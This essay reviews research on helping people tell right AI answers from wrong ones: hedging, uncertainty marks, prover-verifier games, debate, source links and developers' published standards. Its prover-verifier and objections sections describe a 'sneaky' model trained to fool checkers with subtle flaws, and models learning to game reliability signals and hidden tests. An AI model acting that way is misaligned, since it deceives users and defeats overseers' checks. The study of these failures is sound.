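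In a study by Ryser and colleagues, 79% of participants used language models at least weekly, but only 3% of users expressed unrestricted trust. Some said their trust depended on what was at stake. One trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but trusted it only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct.

People have many reasons to use a system they don't fully trust. Their employer may expect it, or it may save time even when they have to check the output. They may also use it for tasks where errors matter little, such as finding ideas for a birthday party. Someone who loses trust in AI might change what they use it for without using it any less.

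Not checking an answer is closer to a sign of trust, but it is also ambiguous. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content.

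These employees may have trusted the output, or they may have lacked the time or motivation to check it. Axios describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers didn't validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A worker in that position can pass on an answer without believing it.

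## Ways to make plausibility a better guide to correctness

A remedy for plausible errors has to make right answers seem right and wrong answers seem wrong. Making every answer sound doubtful doesn't do this. The earlier reader accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, is 70% accurate alone and uses an AI that is 80% accurate. For this reader, the table applies Jin and colleagues' formula for a person and an AI together to two invented kinds of warning.

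| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 83% |
| Warning on every answer | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 81% |
| Warning mostly on wrong answers | 86% | 30% | 56 points | 86% |

When every answer carries a warning, the reader avoids some errors but also replaces many good answers with their own, less accurate ones. With the selective warning, the reader loses about three right answers in every 100 and avoids six wrong ones.

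### Admitting uncertainty

A model could warn readers only when it might be wrong. This requires a signal inside the model that separates right answers from wrong ones, wording that conveys the signal, and readers who respond to the wording. The signal exists to some extent, since Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence predicted the models' errors much better than readers' impressions did.

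Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by asking 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Participants could use any resource, including a web search. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers, half of them wrong, based on the output of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

In two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was wrong.

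| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer was correct | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Said they had searched the web | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant.

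Because exactly half of the AI's answers were right, these figures also show roughly which answers people stopped accepting:

right answers accepted = agreement + accuracy − 50 points

wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 50 points.

Without hedges, people accepted about 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but they suggest that these hedges reduce reliance on right answers little, if at all.

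The hedges were random, so readers couldn't use them to identify wrong answers, and the improvement probably came from extra checking. People in the first-person group said they searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. But they did no better than the people without an AI, who also finished each question about half a minute sooner.

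First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Microsoft still recommends them to designers in *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

#### When hedges cost right answers

Hedges can lead people who don't check answers to reject correct ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began with "I am certain it's". If a model used the first phrase for answers that were right 60% of the time, and people reacted the same way, then out of every 100 answers they would pass up about 58 that were right.

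People also reacted very differently to phrases that a developer might treat as equivalent. They relied on 52% of answers that began with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the exact order may not be reliable.

Developers could choose better phrases by measuring how people read them. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a language model express the same answer in dozens of ways, from very confident to completely unsure, and had people annotate the sentences. A developer could use such data to find the phrase that people read as "about 70% sure" and reserve it for answers with that chance of being right.

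Like other warning signs, hedges become less useful as models improve, so models also need to hedge less. If a model that is 98% accurate hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, a reader who rejects every hedged answer will reject about ten right answers for each wrong one.

#### Marking the doubtful part

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) therefore proposes helping users locate the uncertain parts of a response, evaluate them and decide what to do.

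However, more precise marking can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens, on the relations asserted in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Perhaps marking a few words made the rest of the answer look as if someone had checked it.

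Marks on relations led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, relying instead on the AI's own account of its uncertainty. First-person hedges seem to have had the opposite effect in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues.

### Training answers to be easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers whose mistakes are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. Their method is a game between a large model, the prover, which solves school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores the solutions. In a typical setup the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The game works as follows:

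1. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", at random, and reward it for convincing the verifier. In the helpful role the solution should be right, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the training examples for a fresh verifier, and start another round.

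The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. If a solution scores 2 points above average, the prover's reward is:

| | Right solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role | +2 | −2 |
| Sneaky role | −2 | +2 |

Any solution with a below-average score gets −1, whether or not it is correct. The helpful prover can therefore earn a positive reward only with a solution that is both correct and convincing to the verifier.

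In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier accepts all its solutions, and no sneaky prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a certain kind of equilibrium exactly when this ideal is achievable. The proof assumes that provers can follow any strategy, an assumption that real models can only approximate.

#### What happened to human checkers

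The researchers gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. This prover became the most accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the untrained prover.

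In the game, by contrast, the helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the untrained prover's and correct much more often. But it was still less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Wen and colleagues similarly found in their control experiment that rewarding correctness alone made answers more accurate but hardly more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues reward answers for being both correct and convincing, so an argument can't score well just by sounding right. They suggest that a model could avoid losing accuracy for the sake of legibility by solving the problem in whatever way works best, then writing a separate proof for people to read.

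The game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation. Contractors became worse at spotting them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The sneaky solutions might help train other models to find errors, but a developer would need to keep the sneaky prover away from users.

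The method depends on having a verifier of the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal power, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. The researchers also needed problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but scarce in medicine or politics. Solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge, which is surprising and encouraging, but this evidence comes only from mathematics.

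### Having two models argue

A reader who can't check an answer may still be able to judge between two models that attack each other's arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers to a question. The judge, a person or another model, never saw the story.

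Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked quotations that matched the text. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. That answer was wrong half the time.

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges' accuracy | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges' accuracy | 48% | 54% | 76% |

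The researchers then made the arguments more persuasive by having the models write up to 16 versions and selecting the one most likely to convince a judge. The selection used no information about which answer was right. More persuasive arguments made model judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy, much as RLHF made human evaluators less accurate in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

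Persuasion helped in debate because the model arguing for the right answer gained more from it. Suppose the question is whether a captain left the ship before it exploded. A skilled debater on either side can make a plausible case, but only the one arguing that the captain left can quote the sentence in which the captain boards the lifeboat. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave that sentence out, and the judge may never learn of it.

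The size of this advantage can be expressed in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the right side's rating exceeds the wrong side's by *D* points, the judge chooses correctly with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Judges reach 76% accuracy when the debater arguing for the correct answer has an advantage of about 200 Elo points, and 50% when the debaters are evenly matched. Debate therefore helps judges tell correct answers from incorrect ones only on questions where being right makes an argument easier to win.

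#### Where debate may not help

Other results suggest that this advantage is often small. Kirchner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which debate between people didn't make judges with limited time more accurate. Palta and colleagues found that two-sided arguments made ratings a poorer guide to correctness. Such arguments seemed to help in Palod and colleagues' study, but readers still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

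In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had a text that settled the question, and the judge could trust the marked quotations. Palta and colleagues' arguments appealed only to possibilities that readers already knew about, so neither side had evidence the other lacked. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers may not have been able to follow the mathematics that would have exposed the error.

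Debate also takes a lot of the judge's time. A full transcript could be as long as 900 words, which takes nearly four minutes to read at a typical speed, and the human part of the study used more than a thousand hours of paid time. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept only 21, chosen for how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

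### Checks from outside the model

Other remedies let people compare an answer with something the model didn't write. For a factual claim, the answer could link to the exact passage that supports it. An ordinary citation is weak evidence that an answer is right if, as in the earlier example, a chatbot cites sources almost as often when it is wrong.

Suppose the developer now adds software that compares each claim with the cited passage and removes the link if the passage doesn't support the claim. Links remain on 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of all answers are right, then by the odds rule an answer with a link has a 90% chance of being right, and an answer without one has a 37% chance. Readers would then learn something from the link even if they didn't open it.

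People would still have to judge whether the source is reliable and whether it applies to their case. A heart charity's advice to eat less fat may be sound and may match a claim's wording exactly, but it isn't dietary advice for someone with pancreatic cancer. Even the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study usually gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one.

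For computer programs, tests can replace some of this judgment. A test runs the program on an example and compares the result with what should happen. But a program can pass without doing what its user wanted. If someone asks for a program that sorts names alphabetically, and the test checks only that the names it returns are in order, a program that returns an empty list will pass. A better test would also check that every name is still there.

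Formal proof checkers such as Lean are stricter than tests. They check that a proof is valid for a statement written in the checker's language, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one.

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writing it in Lean carelessly defines "prime" so that it includes every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The checker saves people from reading a long proof line by line, but someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement and its definitions.

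These checks work very well where they exist, but many questions have no test or formal statement. No program can test whether a patient should change jobs, for example, and a source can support the facts in such advice without supporting the conclusion.

### What developers say they want

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have published descriptions of how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and organized it around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

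Another value, human agency, includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The new text also criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model can learn to do this when its training rewards answers that look right.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which the company uses in training. It asks Claude to be "calibrated", which includes acknowledging uncertainty and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty, and rejects hedging everything. The standard therefore rules out both false confidence and a warning on every answer.

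Askell and colleagues also rule out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. This covers what the AI did in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiment, where it promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate facts. Askell and colleagues want people's trust in AI to depend on whether that trust is warranted, which is close to the aim of making plausibility track correctness.

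The documents therefore agree on the goal but differ in approach. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Deciding how strongly to word an answer that is 75% likely to be right is one such hard case.

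#### Whether models follow these standards

OpenAI has published a direct test of its models against an earlier version of the Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 prompts covering 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was at least 6. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe report improvement in areas including honesty and transparency.

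These scores show progress, but they are weak evidence about calibration. The test used fewer than three prompts per requirement, and the prompts described simple everyday situations. The grader was an OpenAI model, which may share some of the tested models' mistakes. More fundamentally, a grader can check whether a single response admits doubt, but measuring calibration requires many answers to questions with known solutions.

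The test also predates the current Spec. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Askell and colleagues similarly admit that Claude's behaviour might not always match Anthropic's constitution, and the company promises to disclose the differences, for example in its published reports on its models. Online notes also titled *Claude's Constitution* mention an Anthropic evaluation of adherence to the document, with honesty as one of its themes.

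Independent evidence is less encouraging. When Kalai and colleagues told leading models from late 2025 that wrong answers would be penalized, the models still guessed too often. Newer models may do better, but a published standard isn't evidence that they do.

### Objections to these remedies

Hedges can evidently work, but their effect depends on the wording, on whether people see several answers, and on whether they have a way to check. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people reacted strongly to some phrases, and first-person hedges improved accuracy in the study by Kim, Liao and colleagues. Signs of confidence had only a small effect in Warren and colleagues' experiment, which gives some support to the objection that readers ignore hedges.

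Checking also takes time, and it becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of all errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, a user has to check 40 answers on average to catch one error, which takes 80 minutes. If 0.5% are wrong, it takes more than 13 hours. That much checking is reasonable for drug doses but not for film recommendations. Links to exact passages, easy-to-follow solutions and automatic tests help mainly by making each check quicker, so that more answers are worth checking.

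The most serious objection is that any new sign of reliability can become a training target, and so become more common without becoming more informative. If raters prefer answers with a modest hedge, RLHF may teach a model to add one to answers that are certainly right. If they prefer answers whose links match their claims, the model may learn to make claims that are easy to match with a link instead of claims that answer the question.

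Kirchner and colleagues observed this process when they rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier. They counted this kind of attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. Those with a hundredth resisted every attack after the initial round, at least while the training ran.

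A sign of reliability can therefore remain useful under some pressure if the checker is strong enough and has learned from earlier attempts to fool it. Developers can also keep some checks out of training, such as a hidden set of tests or a panel of experts with plenty of time, so that the model can't learn to exploit them. But if developers repeatedly use the same hidden check to decide which models to release, they will gradually select for models that pass it, including some that pass for the wrong reasons.
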